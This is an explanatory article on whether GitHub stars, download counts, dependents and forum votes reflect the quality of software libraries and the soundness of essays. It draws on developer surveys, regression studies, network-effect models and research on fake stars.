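# Popularity as a measure of quality in software libraries and essays

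## What popularity, quality and agreement mean

The popularity of a software library or an essay is the extent to which people use it, share it or approve of it. Websites show popularity through public counts, called popularity metrics, such as stars and downloads for libraries and votes and shares for essays. Developers often take a high count as a sign that a library is good, and readers often take one as a sign that an essay is right. Sceptics hold that libraries become popular mainly because they are convenient, and essays mainly because their readers already agreed with them.

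A software library is code that a programmer publishes so that other people can call it from their own programs. A developer who needs to handle dates, for example, can install a date library instead of writing code to handle leap years. *Our Software Dependency Problem* (Cox, 2019), which draws on years of work on Google's code and the Go programming language, explains that the developer then relies on someone else, often a stranger, to design, test, debug and maintain that code. Any flaw in it becomes a flaw in the developer's program.

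### Choosing by stars and believing by votes

Suppose a developer has to show dates on a web page and is choosing between two JavaScript libraries, Moment and Luxon. Both are on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code and lets users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Moment had 48,076 stars in May 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Luxon had about 16,400 a year later, according to Star History's *moment/luxon*, so a developer choosing by stars would pick Moment.

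Moment's own maintainers write in their GitHub notice, Moment.js' *moment/moment*, "In most cases, you should choose a different library." Moment.js' *Project Status Update* of August 2026 still describes Moment as a legacy project, and the maintainers had given their reasons in 2020. Moment's date objects are mutable, so a calculation can change the original date instead of producing a new one, which surprises most new users. The library also adds a lot to the size of a web page. Luxon, which belongs to the same GitHub organisation, avoids some of that added size by using the time zone support built into browsers.

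Suppose a reader with a free evening and no training in labour economics finds two forum essays about the four-day working week. One, with 400 votes, argues that it raises output; the other, with 15, argues that it lowers output. The reader has no easy way to check the studies that either essay cites, and comes away believing the first.

Both people are relying on a proxy, a quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. This is common. When Alifanov, Almetov and colleagues (2024), in *Developers' Perception*, asked 102 programmers to rank five libraries by quality from a table of ten metrics, more of them put stars first than any other metric. Researchers do something similar. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) lists several studies that used stars to choose projects to analyse, including one about software defects. Using stars to judge quality assumes that stars measure popularity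 and that popularity indicates quality, and either assumption can be wrong. *Understanding the Factors that Impact the Popularity of GitHub Repositories* (2016) gives an example that goes against the first assumption, in which a developer who finds problems in a project may star it to come back and study them.

### What makes a library good

The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), ties a product's quality to the goals of the people it affects, and so has no single scale from bad to good. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a short summary of the standard, lists nine characteristics. Most arguments about libraries concern four properties, which roughly match entries in the standard:

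- Maintainable code is code that its maintainers can change effectively and without undue effort.
- A library with few defects does what its specification promises, for as long as it should. The standard has a subheading for this, "faultlessness".
- A secure library protects data, so that people and other programs get only the access they are entitled to.
- Fitness for a task means that the library's functions meet the needs of a particular use, under the conditions of that use.

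A library can do well on some of these and badly on others. Cox names PCRE, a library for searching text by pattern, among packages of "high-quality, debugged code that required significant expertise to develop". When Cox and Jeff Dean began building a public code search engine at Google in 2006, PCRE looked like the obvious choice. Google's security team then warned them about its history of buffer overflows, a kind of memory error that attackers can exploit, especially in the part that reads the search pattern. This mattered a great deal because the service would accept patterns from anyone on the internet. In one basic speed test, a search tool built on PCRE also ran 70 times slower than the fastest alternative. The team wrote a replacement. PCRE remained a good library for many other people, who were searching their own files with their own patterns, but its popularity didn't show whether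 it suited this job.

### What makes an essay right

An essay can be good because its argument is strong or because its conclusion is true, and the two are easy to confuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but a bad argument may have one too. In the encyclopedia's example, John Paul II is said to be a pope because every pope lives at the Vatican and he lives there. When he was pope, the premises and the conclusion were all true, but the argument was still invalid, since the same reasoning would show that any Vatican resident is a pope. People who already know the conclusion is true can easily miss the flaw, and psychologists use arguments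 of this kind to test whether people are judging the reasoning or the conclusion.

Most essays offer evidence that makes a conclusion more likely, rather than proving it deductively, so readers can tell very little about an argument's strength from its form. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, gives the example of arguing that a drug is safe because trials have found no side effects. That argument is much stronger after fifty careful trials than after one sloppy trial, though its form is the same.

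Hahn also distinguishes an argument's strength from its persuasiveness. Psychologists who study persuasion often show arguments to a panel and treat the ones it rates highly as strong. Hahn objects that this shows only that the panel found those arguments strong, since a majority opinion doesn't settle whether they are. The same objection applies to vote counts: even if every voter had read the whole essay and judged it honestly, 400 votes would show only that it had persuaded or pleased 400 people.

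### Four causes of popularity

People who use these metrics hope that quality causes the high numbers. It does so when people notice that something is good and choose or recommend it for that reason. Noticing quality takes effort. For a library, Cox advises reading some of the code, running the tests, looking through the bug reports and checking for past security problems.

Convenience is anything that makes something easier to adopt, such as simple installation, good documentation, familiarity, and help when things go wrong. Its effect is clearest in very small libraries. Cox describes one called escape-string-regexp, which contains a single eight-line function. Nobody would have bothered to publish so little code when installing a library took an afternoon of manual work. Package managers, which download and install libraries automatically, then removed almost all of that work. By January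 2019, 30% of the 750,000 packages on NPM, the main JavaScript collection, depended on escape-string-regexp directly or indirectly. The code may be good, but it is so widely used because adding it was even easier than writing the function. Essays can be convenient too, for example by being short and clearly written.

Agreement is how closely an essay's conclusion matches what its readers believed before reading it. A reader who votes for an essay because they agree with it would also have voted for a weaker essay on the same side. The closest equivalent for libraries is programmers' loyalty to a particular coding style, but its effect is much weaker.

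Exposure is the number of people who come across a thing for any reason, such as a famous author, a place on a front page or an early start. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) treats GitHub stars as a sign of visibility more than of use. A technical library that works in the background may have many downloads but few stars. Owners who want more stars can also promote their projects.

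These causes reinforce one another, and Moment is an example. In September 2020, when its maintainers began discouraging new use, it had over 12 million downloads a week. By August 2026 that number had more than tripled, although the library had gained no new features. The maintainers believe that most of the growth comes from AI coding agents, which learned from code and tutorials full of Moment and so add it to projects, often without a person deliberately choosing it. Download counts, which the maintainers call imprecise, cannot confirm this explanation. If they are right, years of exposure made Moment familiar, which made it the convenient option, and its popularity kept growing after its maintainers had recommended other libraries.

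### When convenience is part of quality

The dispute about libraries is partly about what "quality" means. *ISO 25010*, a web guide to the standard, defines quality as the degree to which a system satisfies the stated and implied needs of its various stakeholders. A developer with a deadline needs a library they can understand in time to meet it. One of the standard's nine quality characteristics, "interaction capability" (called usability until 2023), is largely about this. By this definition, ease of use is part of quality, so a library that gains users because it is easy to use gains them because of its quality.

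Convenience can also be a sign of quality in the narrower sense. Cox reasons that authors who can explain a design clearly to a reader are more likely to have explained it well to the computer. Sometimes convenience and quality simply coexist. The developers of SQLite, a database library, work on more than a hundred orderly source files, with over 30,000 test cases. They automatically generate a single file of 200,000 lines for release because it is easier for users to install, although that file looks like terrible engineering.

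The dispute is about more than words because a library's convenience and its defects can affect different people. The developer who installs the library enjoys its convenience on the first day. Its defects may harm whoever maintains the program three years later, or customers whose data leaks, and ISO/IEC counts the public among a product's stakeholders. So the claim that libraries are popular for convenience rather than quality is meaningful only if quality means maintainable code, few defects and security, which the first day does not reveal. Fitness for a task is part of both convenience and quality. For example, Moment's maintainers accept that a project whose calendar widget already requires Moment may do better to use it throughout than to add a second date library.

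### Popularity as evidence

Popularity could be a useful sign of quality without being a strong one, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Hahn calls evidence with a high ratio diagnostic. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. "No side effects have been found" is such an observation when nobody has run a trial, because it would hold of a safe drug and a dangerous one alike. To update a belief, one expresses it as odds and multiplies:

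odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of good libraries become popular and 20% of bad ones do. Learning that a library is popular then multiplies the odds that it is good by 30/20, or 1.5. A developer who thought the library was as likely to be good as bad should move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. Popular libraries are therefore better on average, but if good and bad libraries are equally common, two in five popular ones are still bad. A developer who began at 20% should rise only to about 27%. Unpopularity is even weaker evidence. Since 70% of good libraries and 80% of bad ones are unpopular, learning that a library is unpopular should lower the first developer's estimate from 50% to about 47%.

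The size of the count affects this calculation only through the ratio between the share of good libraries that become popular and the share of bad ones that do. If only 3% of good libraries and 2% of bad ones became popular, popularity would be ten times rarer and exactly as informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states the general rule that the absolute size of a likelihood is irrelevant to the strength of the evidence. A developer considering a library with 48,000 stars therefore needs to know how much rarer such totals are among bad libraries than among good ones.

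The answer also depends on which libraries are being compared. Developers rarely hear of an obscure library that has no merit, so the obscure ones they do know tend to have some. Suppose the invented world has 1,000 good libraries and 1,000 bad ones. Developers hear of every popular library, but of only 10% of the good unpopular ones and 1% of the bad unpopular ones, through word of mouth. They then know of 500 popular libraries, 300 of them good, and 78 unpopular ones, 70 of them good. Among the libraries they know, an unpopular one is more likely to be good than a popular one (90% against 60%), even though the opposite is true across all 2,000 libraries.

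An essay needs two ratios, one for the strength of its argument and one for the truth of its conclusion, and they can differ sharply. If the members of a forum vote for whatever they already believe, their votes carry no information about the argument, because a weak essay on the favoured side gets as many votes as a brilliant one. The votes may still carry information about the conclusion, since they amount to a poll, but they are only as good a guide to the truth as the voters' prior beliefs were. If the members are structural engineers and the subject is bridges, true conclusions will probably get more votes than false ones. Hahn analyses appeals to authority in the same way: an authority's opinion is worth something when relevant expertise makes the authority more likely to give it if the claim is true, and little when it rests on power alone.

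### What would count against each claim

The claim about libraries is that convenience explains more of the variation in popularity than maintainability, defects and security do. The claim would be doubtful if the better-built of two equally convenient libraries regularly attracted far more users. Evidence that developers read the code and run the tests before adopting a library, and reject convenient ones that fail, would also weaken it.

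The claim about essays is that readers' prior agreement explains more of the vote than the strength of the argument does. It would count against this claim if readers who reject a conclusion voted for good arguments in its favour about as often as readers who accept it, or if a well-argued essay beat a poorly argued one by a similar margin among audiences with opposite beliefs.

A correlation between popularity and quality would not refute either claim, because popularity can also affect quality. Cox points out that bugs should be found faster when a library has more users, so a library may be good because it is popular. *What's in a GitHub Star?* relays a warning from Herraiz and colleagues that popularity can also affect how good software seems. Quality ratings are therefore most useful when the raters have not seen the popularity count. The absence of a correlation would not prove either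 claim, since exposure alone could produce that result. If identical items ended up with very different counts because one had a lucky start, both claims would be wrong about the main cause.

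## How developers choose a library

Whether libraries become popular for their quality depends largely on what developers check before installing them. For *How do people decide?*, Tanzil, Uddin and Barcomb (2024) interviewed 24 software professionals in nine countries and divided the choice of a library into five steps: search, compare, review, integrate and maintain. At each step, some facts take a minute to find and others take hours or days.

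### From a need to an installed package

A developer whose program must read spreadsheets that customers upload first has to decide whether to use a library at all. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists other decisions, which AI coding agents now face too, such as which package and version to adopt and whether a library already in the project would do. The developer will find it harder to judge how long the code would take to write than what it has to do. Tanzil and colleagues found that inexperienced developers sometimes write their own version because they can't estimate the work.

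Developers often start by asking other people. One of the 24 professionals asks colleagues first and searches Google only if none of them has an answer. A colleague can name a library in a minute and say whether it worked. Finding out whether a library unknown to the team would work better takes far longer, so familiar libraries have an advantage.

The developer then compares the candidates' web pages, which show each project's stars, licence, last release date and readme, an introductory text that usually explains what the library does and how to install it. Comparing five libraries this way takes a few minutes. *Selecting Third-Party Libraries* (Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues, 2020) quotes a developer who discards any project that has been inactive for a year. The pages don't show whether a library misreads certain dates or crashes on a damaged file. To learn that, the developer would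 have to read the code, or build awkward spreadsheets and check the results.

How much review a library gets depends on the employer. For *TrustSECO*, Jansen (2021) interviewed twelve software professionals, three of whom described a formal procedure. At a defence ministry, a new package first goes into an isolated zone, where staff analyse it by hand and with automated tools. Most of the others just discussed the library with their team. Anyone can look up a licence or a published vulnerability in minutes, but an expert might need days to find an unreported one.

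Finally, the developer installs the library and tries it. In an afternoon, they can learn whether it is easy to use and can read a sample spreadsheet, but not how it will handle files from a thousand customers or whether anyone will still be fixing it in three years. Installing it also installs every library it needs, and the developer may never look at those.

### What developers say they look for

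Larios Vargas and colleagues drew up a list of 26 factors from interviews with 16 developers. They then asked 115 people, mostly developers and software architects, how much each factor influences their choice. These are seven of the results:

| Factor | High influence | No influence |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity and stability | 62% | 0% |
| Ease of use | 55% | 3% |
| Documentation | 51% | 1% |
| Active maintenance | 44% | 7% |
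| Security | 39% | 4% |
| Popularity | 30% | 10% |
| Thorough testing | 11% | 18% |

Ease of use and documentation, both forms of convenience, rank above security and far above testing. The top answer, maturity and stability, is closer to quality, but the developers in the interviews had no standard way to measure stability. One inferred it from the number of other packages that depend on a library. Popularity may therefore have more influence than its row in the table suggests, because some people use it to judge the factors ranked above it.

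Developers' priorities also depend on the project. Tanzil and colleagues describe a pattern they call "Just Do It", in which developers take whatever is easy to install and use. One interviewee did this for a short promotion because the code would soon be retired and wouldn't need maintenance. Teams that build long-lived products look harder for stable, well-maintained libraries. Convenience therefore explains the choice much better for some projects than for others, although *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that developers in general apply no clear rationale and take what meets the immediate need.

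### Stars as a quick check

For *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente emailed people who had recently starred one of 4,370 popular projects, and 791 replied. When asked whether they consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project, 73% of the 777 who answered said yes. One called the star count the best "metric at a glance for whether a package is production ready". Another notices only whether a project has hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of stars. The share among all developers is probably lower, since everyone in the sample had starred something recently. Among those who said yes, 26.5% volunteered that stars influence them strongly, and 29.3% that stars are one factor among several.

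The same people explained why they had starred the project they were emailed about, and could give more than one reason. About 52.5% wanted to show appreciation, 51.1% were bookmarking the project, and 36.7% had used it or were using it. One person starred the project because it "looks nice", and another because they wanted to try it later. Some people may not have thought to mention that they used the project, but a developer who takes 10,000 stars to mean 10,000 satisfied users is probably overestimating by a lot, even before allowing for fake stars.

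### What heavily used packages have in common

Developers may choose libraries for different reasons than they give in surveys. Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab (2022), in *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?*, studied both stated reasons and actual choices for npm, the JavaScript package collection. They first asked 118 developers to rate 17 factors from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Documentation averaged 4.64, downloads 4.30, stars 3.97, freedom from vulnerable code 3.70, and test code only 3.14.

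They then took the 6,924 packages with more than 100 dependents. They counted a dependent only if it lists the package directly, so each one represents roughly one decision to choose that package. They called the top fifth "highly selected" and compared it with the bottom fifth. After they dropped packages with missing data, 2,527 remained. They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds that a package is highly selected, holding the other factors constant. Given one package from each group, the model ranks the highly selected one higher about 74% of the time.

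The Wald statistic measures how strong the evidence is that a factor matters after controlling for the others. It was 63.0 for downloads, 24.2 for stars, 16.5 for the share of versions with known vulnerabilities, 11.6 for the length of the readme and 4.6 for having a test script. How often the maintainers changed the code or released new versions made no significant difference.

The result for downloads is close to circular, because installing a package also downloads everything it depends on, so a library with many dependents gets many downloads through them. Developers may also star a library because they use it.

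Developers say they avoid vulnerable packages, yet packages with a larger share of vulnerable versions were more likely to be in the top group. Perhaps few developers check for vulnerabilities, or perhaps more people look for flaws in widely used packages and so find more. This regression can't rule out the second explanation, called detection bias.

The finding on readme length best fits the convenience explanation. Packages with longer readmes were more likely to be highly selected, even after controlling for downloads and stars, and the evidence for this was stronger than for tests. But Mujahid and colleagues measured length in characters, and a long readme can be confusing. Popularity might also lead to longer readmes, as maintainers add answers to questions that users keep asking. The comparison with tests is also weaker than it looks, because a package can list a test script without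 having real tests. Every package in the study had more than 100 dependents, so the results distinguish very popular packages from fairly popular ones but don't show why most packages stay obscure.

### Relying on other users to find the bugs

Half of the people Jansen interviewed named the number of users as a reason to trust a package, while only three named the quality of the code. Those who named the number of users reasoned that many users are in effect testing the package, so someone will eventually run into any bug. They also expected someone to fix the bug quickly, since it affects many people.

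The first step works well for faults that appear in ordinary use. If a popular spreadsheet library dropped the last row of every file, thousands of people would notice within days. It works less well for security flaws such as PCRE's memory errors, which people searching their own files might not trigger for years.

*DCI* (2026) offers some support for the second step, citing a finding that popular packages fix vulnerabilities 32% faster. But having many users doesn't guarantee an active maintainer. *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) describes is-number, a tiny package that checks whether a value is a number. It had four contributors and had gone six years without an update. One user, pointing to its 69 million weekly downloads, asked the maintainer to merge improvements others had already written. Many of those downloads probably came from people who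 had never chosen the package, because larger tools install it automatically.

In *Why Do Developers Use Trivial Packages?*, Abdalkareem, Nourry and colleagues (2017) compared developers' trust in trivial packages with how well those packages were tested. They defined a trivial package as one with at most 35 lines of code and a low complexity score, such as is-positive, which only checks whether a number is greater than zero. Such packages made up 16.8% of npm and 113 of its 1,000 most depended-upon packages. Of 88 developers who used trivial packages, 54.6% said they did so because the packages were well implemented and tested, and 47.7% because they saved time. But only 45.2% of the trivial packages on npm had any tests. Most named a test script, but npm accepts any name in that field. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports a later study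 by Abdalkareem's group, which found that around 28% of trivial packages on npm and 49% on PyPI, the main Python collection, had tests.

These figures cover all trivial packages, so the ones the 88 developers had chosen may have been better tested. Larger packages were only slightly better tested. Some developers also meant something different by "tested". One wrote that the code was "tested and used by many", which Abdalkareem and colleagues call being "deployment tested". That is reasonable to rely on when a function is three lines long and has few ways to fail, so although the developers were often wrong about the tests, they didn't necessarily choose badly. Trivial packages don't seem unusually insecure, either. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) found a negligible difference in known vulnerabilities between trivial and other packages.

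### "Worse is better"

Programmers argued about popularity and quality long before GitHub. In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, Gabriel tried to explain why Unix and C had spread so much further than Lisp, a language he admired and worked on. He contrasts two styles of design. In "the right thing", a program must be correct in every respect, and a simple interface matters more than a simple implementation. In "worse is better", a simple implementation matters most, and it is "slightly better to be simple than correct".

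Gabriel's example is a program that calls the operating system for a slow operation and is interrupted partway through. Under the first style, the system recovers by itself, which is complicated to build. Early Unix sometimes returned an error code instead, and the programmer had to write extra code to check for it and try again.

Gabriel argues that the simpler style of software wins because of how software spreads. Simple software is easy to adapt to new machines and runs well on small, slow ones. If it does half of what people want, and that is enough for them, it soon appears everywhere. Its users come to expect less. Because there are many of them, more experts work on improving it, until it is nearly as good as the rival that was designed properly. Meanwhile, the rival arrives late or runs only on expensive machines. Gabriel adds that the first version has to be "basically good", a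 condition often left out by people who repeat the slogan "worse is better".

This supports the sceptics' view that the better design can lose, but the convenience Unix offered was availability. It made the programmer's work harder in the example above, but it ran on whatever computer people had. Package managers have made most libraries about equally available, so this advantage counts for less among libraries than it did among operating systems. Gabriel himself had doubts about the argument. Under the pen name Nickieben Bourbaki, he later wrote a rebuttal, *Worse is Better is Worse*, in which he called it "dangerously wrong" to have published the original.

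In *Being Popular*, Graham (2001) argues that, with enough time and enough early users, a programming language becomes "about as popular as it deserves to be". He accepts that most programmers use what someone else tells them to use, and that old software and hype also affect popularity. But he thinks that expert programmers recognise a good language, and that other people copy them or work for them. He also argues that popularity improves a language further, because users ask for changes. Lisp, for instance, gained macros, which let programmers extend the language, after people at MIT had spent a couple of years writing real programs in it.

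Part of this conclusion follows from Graham's definition, because he counts a language as good if and only if expert programmers like it. His argument also depends on the experts being the people whom others copy. Several people told Tanzil and colleagues that experience or confidence shapes a team's choice. Although being vocal is a poor sign of expertise, one said that the more vocal developers often sway the choice.

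Graham's comparison with shoes is harder to dismiss. A library that nobody can work out how to use is a bad tool, just as a shoe that pinches is a bad shoe, however elegant it looks. A large user base is also useful in itself because it supplies answers to common questions, worked examples, bug reports and new colleagues who already know the library. One developer in the star survey preferred frameworks with more stars "because of the continuous support they have". A developer with a deadline is right to value this support, even if it is no evidence that the code is well written.

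### Network effects and switching costs

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur used a model of competing technologies to show that network effects can make an inferior product win even when everyone chooses sensibly.

Suppose, with invented scores, that developers are choosing between two new spreadsheet libraries, A and B. Half of them prefer A's style, so to them A is worth 10 points and B is worth 6. For the other half, B is worth 10 and A is worth 6. Each existing user of a library adds 1 point to its value for the next developer by providing answers and examples. Developers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks the library with the higher total, or the one whose style they prefer if the totals are tied.

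At first, each developer chooses the library they prefer. Chance soon puts one library ahead, just as a series of coin tosses drifts towards heads or tails. Once library A has five more users than B, even developers who prefer B's style choose A, because the 5-point benefit of its extra users outweighs their 4-point preference for B. Every later developer also chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. It takes 25 arrivals on average for one library to gain a five-user lead, and A and B are equally likely to do so first. Without the network effect, each library would have kept about half the developers.

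Now suppose B is better built, which makes it worth 2 extra points to everyone. B then needs a lead of only three users to win over A's supporters, while A needs a lead of seven to win over B's. Because the early arrivals are still random, A reaches its lead first 30% of the time and takes the whole market despite being the worse library. A's popularity then gives the next developer a good reason to choose it, even though A became popular by luck.

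The outcome depends on the network effect being large compared with the differences in taste. If extra users stopped adding value once a library had three, no lead in the earlier case where A and B are equally well built could be worth more than 3 points, which is less than the 4-point difference in taste. Nobody would abandon their preferred style, and both libraries would survive. Such a limit may be more realistic for a small library that needs little explanation than for a large framework with its own tutorials, plug-ins and job advertisements.

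In Arthur's model, developers choose once and never reconsider. Real developers can switch, but as *A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers* (2019) notes, moving to a new library means rewriting part of the program. The effort of rewriting is a switching cost. If B would be worth 3 points more than A to a team that already uses A, but rewriting the code would subtract 5, the team should stay with A. A new team with the same needs has no code to rewrite, so it should choose B. A library can therefore keep its users for years after new teams have good reason to choose another.

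Some teams plan ahead to make libraries easier to replace. One professional whom Tanzil and colleagues interviewed had worked on a program of two million lines that used fewer than 20 outside libraries. The team put a thin layer of its own code around each library, so the rest of the program never called it directly. To replace a library, the team would mainly have to rewrite that layer.

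## What stars, downloads and dependents count

A library gains a star when a GitHub user clicks a button, a download when a server sends out a file, and a dependent when another project lists it in a configuration file. Starring takes the least effort, and bots can do it too.

### Stars

A person stars a project by opening its page and clicking "Star", as GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* explains. They don't have to install the library or open any of its files, and the star remains until they remove it.

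A burst of publicity can therefore raise a count permanently. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied 15 frameworks for building AI agents. One of them, AutoGPT, gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 as demonstrations spread on social media. It tended to get stuck in loops that used up its users' paid credits, and interest soon fell. By March 2026, AutoGPT had about 9 code contributors for every 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for LangChain, which had gained stars steadily for years. Contributors aren't the same as users, but the gap suggests that many of AutoGPT's stars came from onlookers.

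A star also belongs to a repository, the place on GitHub where a project keeps its code, while developers install packages, and the link between the two can be misleading. Koch, Klein and Johns (2024), in *The Fault in Our Stars*, found that the charting package Highcharts had 165 million downloads but apparently only 203 stars, because its npm page linked to a secondary repository. The main repository had 11,683. A Ruby package with 1,953 downloads appeared to have over 216,000 stars because it listed the repository of React, a famous JavaScript library, as its own.

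### Downloads

npm adds one download each time its servers successfully send out a package file. As npm's *numeric precision matters* explains, the total includes requests from robots that download every package for analysis and from mirrors, which are copies of the whole collection. It also includes build servers, the machines that assemble and test a program, often after every change. A build server that starts each job with an empty disk downloads every library again. A computer that keeps a copy in a cache does not, so caching lowers the count.

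Katz (2018), in *Don’t believe the download numbers when evaluating open source projects*, points out that a library's download count can reflect how busy a team is, because the team's builds add to it. In an invented example, only one team uses library A. Its ten developers each submit four changes a day, and every change starts a build that downloads A onto five fresh machines. That makes 200 downloads a day, or 4,000 in a month of 20 working days. Library B gains 400 new users in the same month, who each install it once. A has ten times as many downloads as B that month, although only one team uses it. If that team began keeping a copy on a shared server, A's count would fall to about one download per version, even though the team used it as much as before.

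As with is-number, many downloads happen because other packages require the library. The Python package six, which helps code run on both Python 2 and Python 3, was among the 20 most downloaded Python packages in 2025, long after most developers had stopped using Python 2. Estève traces this to python-dateutil in *PyPI in the face*. Popular packages such as pandas require python-dateutil, which still requires six.

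Estève also examined scikit-learn, a machine learning library with about 100 million downloads and 1.2 million website visitors a month. Many users never visit the website, but a gap that large suggests that machines make most of the downloads. In one day's data from May 2025, over half came from Amazon Linux, an operating system common on Amazon's cloud servers. Only 10–15% carried the label that identifies automated builds, so excluding labelled builds wouldn't reduce the total to downloads made by people.

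Some download counts are hard to explain. Scikit-learn requires joblib, so joblib should have at least as many downloads, but in May 2025 joblib had 87 million and scikit-learn had 102 million. Estève suspects that pip, Python's standard installer, sometimes downloads many versions of scikit-learn while searching for a compatible one, but he isn't sure. In the 2023 forum post *Package in PyPI suddenly getting huge increase in downloads?*, a package's maintainer reported that its daily downloads, usually 20 to 40, had reached 5,402, nearly all from Windows computers. The maintainer suspected a bug somewhere.

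PyPI doesn't display download counts on its package pages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives their inaccuracy as one reason, and adds that a project can be good with few downloads or bad with many.

### Dependents

A JavaScript project lists the libraries it needs in a file called package.json, and other languages have similar files. GitHub's *Secure at every step* (2020) describes how GitHub reads these files across millions of repositories to work out which projects depend on which packages. Each project counts once, no matter how often its owners build it. In the invented example, A would gain one dependent if its team had one project, while B could gain up to 400 from its 400 adopters.

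GitHub's *About the dependency graph* states that the site's lists of dependents exclude private repositories, so a library that hundreds of banks use internally may look almost unused. The "Used by" box appears on a project's page only once more than 100 repositories depend on the package.

A project can count as a dependent even if nobody working on it chose the library, because GitHub also reads lockfiles, which record the exact packages an installation uses, including those that other packages require. Mujahid and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only direct listings. But a direct listing stays in the file until someone deletes it, even if the program no longer calls the library or nobody runs the program anymore.

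People can manufacture dependents too. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 program that generated spam npm packages, each with a huge number of dependencies. Every package listed as a dependency gained dependents and downloads.

### How far the metrics agree

Some of these counts rank libraries quite differently, which suggests that they don't all reflect the same underlying popularity. Zerouali and colleagues compared nine metrics for 175,774 npm packages that were at least two years old, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two metrics put packages in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.73 between GitHub stars and forks (copies of a repository, usually made to change the code), but only 0.42 between downloads and direct dependents.

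The rankings differed widely at the top, where developers are most likely to look. Zerouali and colleagues compared the top 1,000 packages by direct dependents with the top 1,000 on five other measures, including downloads and a combined GitHub score. Only 51 packages appeared on all six lists. Calling a package one of the thousand most popular therefore means little without naming the metric.

Koch and colleagues compared stars with total downloads for 925,978 packages in three languages, leaving out any with fewer than 1,000 downloads. They calculated each distance correlation from a sample of 10,000 packages. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and also picks up relationships that don't follow a straight line, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Zerouali and colleagues.

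| Language | Packages | Correlation between stars and downloads | Many downloads, few stars | Many stars, few downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 90,882 | 0.47 | 25.4% | 0.4% |
| Ruby | 108,409 | 0.33 | 20.9% | 1.8% |
| JavaScript | 726,687 | 0.14 | 6.9% | 6.4% |

A large share of PHP and Ruby packages have many downloads and few stars. These are probably small utilities like six, which developers install as dependencies of other packages but rarely star. JavaScript has far more packages with the opposite pattern of many stars and few downloads. Koch and colleagues attribute this to websites that load libraries directly from a public server, since npm's download count doesn't include those loads.

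To get closer to real use, they also looked for 58 JavaScript libraries on the front pages of the 100,000 most popular websites, though their crawler could reach only about 71% of the sites. They recognised a library by traces such as a distinctive error message. The number of deployments they detected correlated almost equally with stars (0.61) and downloads (0.63).

That result is better for both metrics than the JavaScript row of the table suggests, but it covers only 58 libraries, all of which run in a visitor's browser and leave recognisable code. Stars and deployments could still differ widely for individual libraries. Svelte, a tool for building web pages, had 74,523 stars and four detected deployments. jQuery Migrate, which keeps old code working with newer versions of the jQuery library, had 1,966 stars and 9,775 deployments. The crawler may have missed some uses of Svelte, since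 tools that compress a website's code can remove the traces, but a developer who used stars to judge which of the two was more widely deployed would have chosen the wrong one.

### Fake stars

Sellers offer GitHub stars for as little as $0.10 each, often in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) introduces StarScout, a detector for fake stars, and applies it to public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which include 326 million stars.

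StarScout searches for two patterns that sellers can't easily avoid. The "low activity" pattern is an account that stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appears again. Sellers who reuse accounts tend to leave a "lockstep" pattern, in which the same accounts star the same repositories within short periods. For this pattern, StarScout looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

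This produced about six million suspected fake stars. Some were on popular repositories that had probably bought none, since fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars and where, in at least one month, there were more than 50 of them and they made up most of the new stars. That left 3.81 million stars on 18,617 repositories.

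He and colleagues tested their detector, StarScout, on a known malware campaign, and it found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories, or 81%. How often StarScout flags stars wrongly is harder to measure, because nobody outside the trade can confirm that a given star was bought. As an indirect check, they looked at how many repositories had since disappeared from GitHub, and found that 90% of the flagged ones had, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that StarScout finds repositories that GitHub wants to remove. It is weaker evidence of how well StarScout detects honest-looking companies that buy a few hundred stars, because GitHub has less reason to delete their repositories.

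Most of the buyers were probably criminals. Judging by their names, the deleted repositories offered pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots, which He and colleagues believe were mostly disguised malware. They sorted about 580 of the surviving repositories by type and found that 23% were spam or phishing, 17% were about AI and 13% were about blockchain. Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories were linked to packages in collections such as npm and PyPI, and about 70% of those packages had no dependents. A developer comparing established libraries will therefore seldom come across bought stars, but someone searching GitHub for a free trading bot may well find them.

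The trade in fake stars has continued. *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, June 2026) reported on cryptocurrency-stealing malware that used fake stars as cover. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) described a December campaign against gamers that involved hundreds of thousands of stars.

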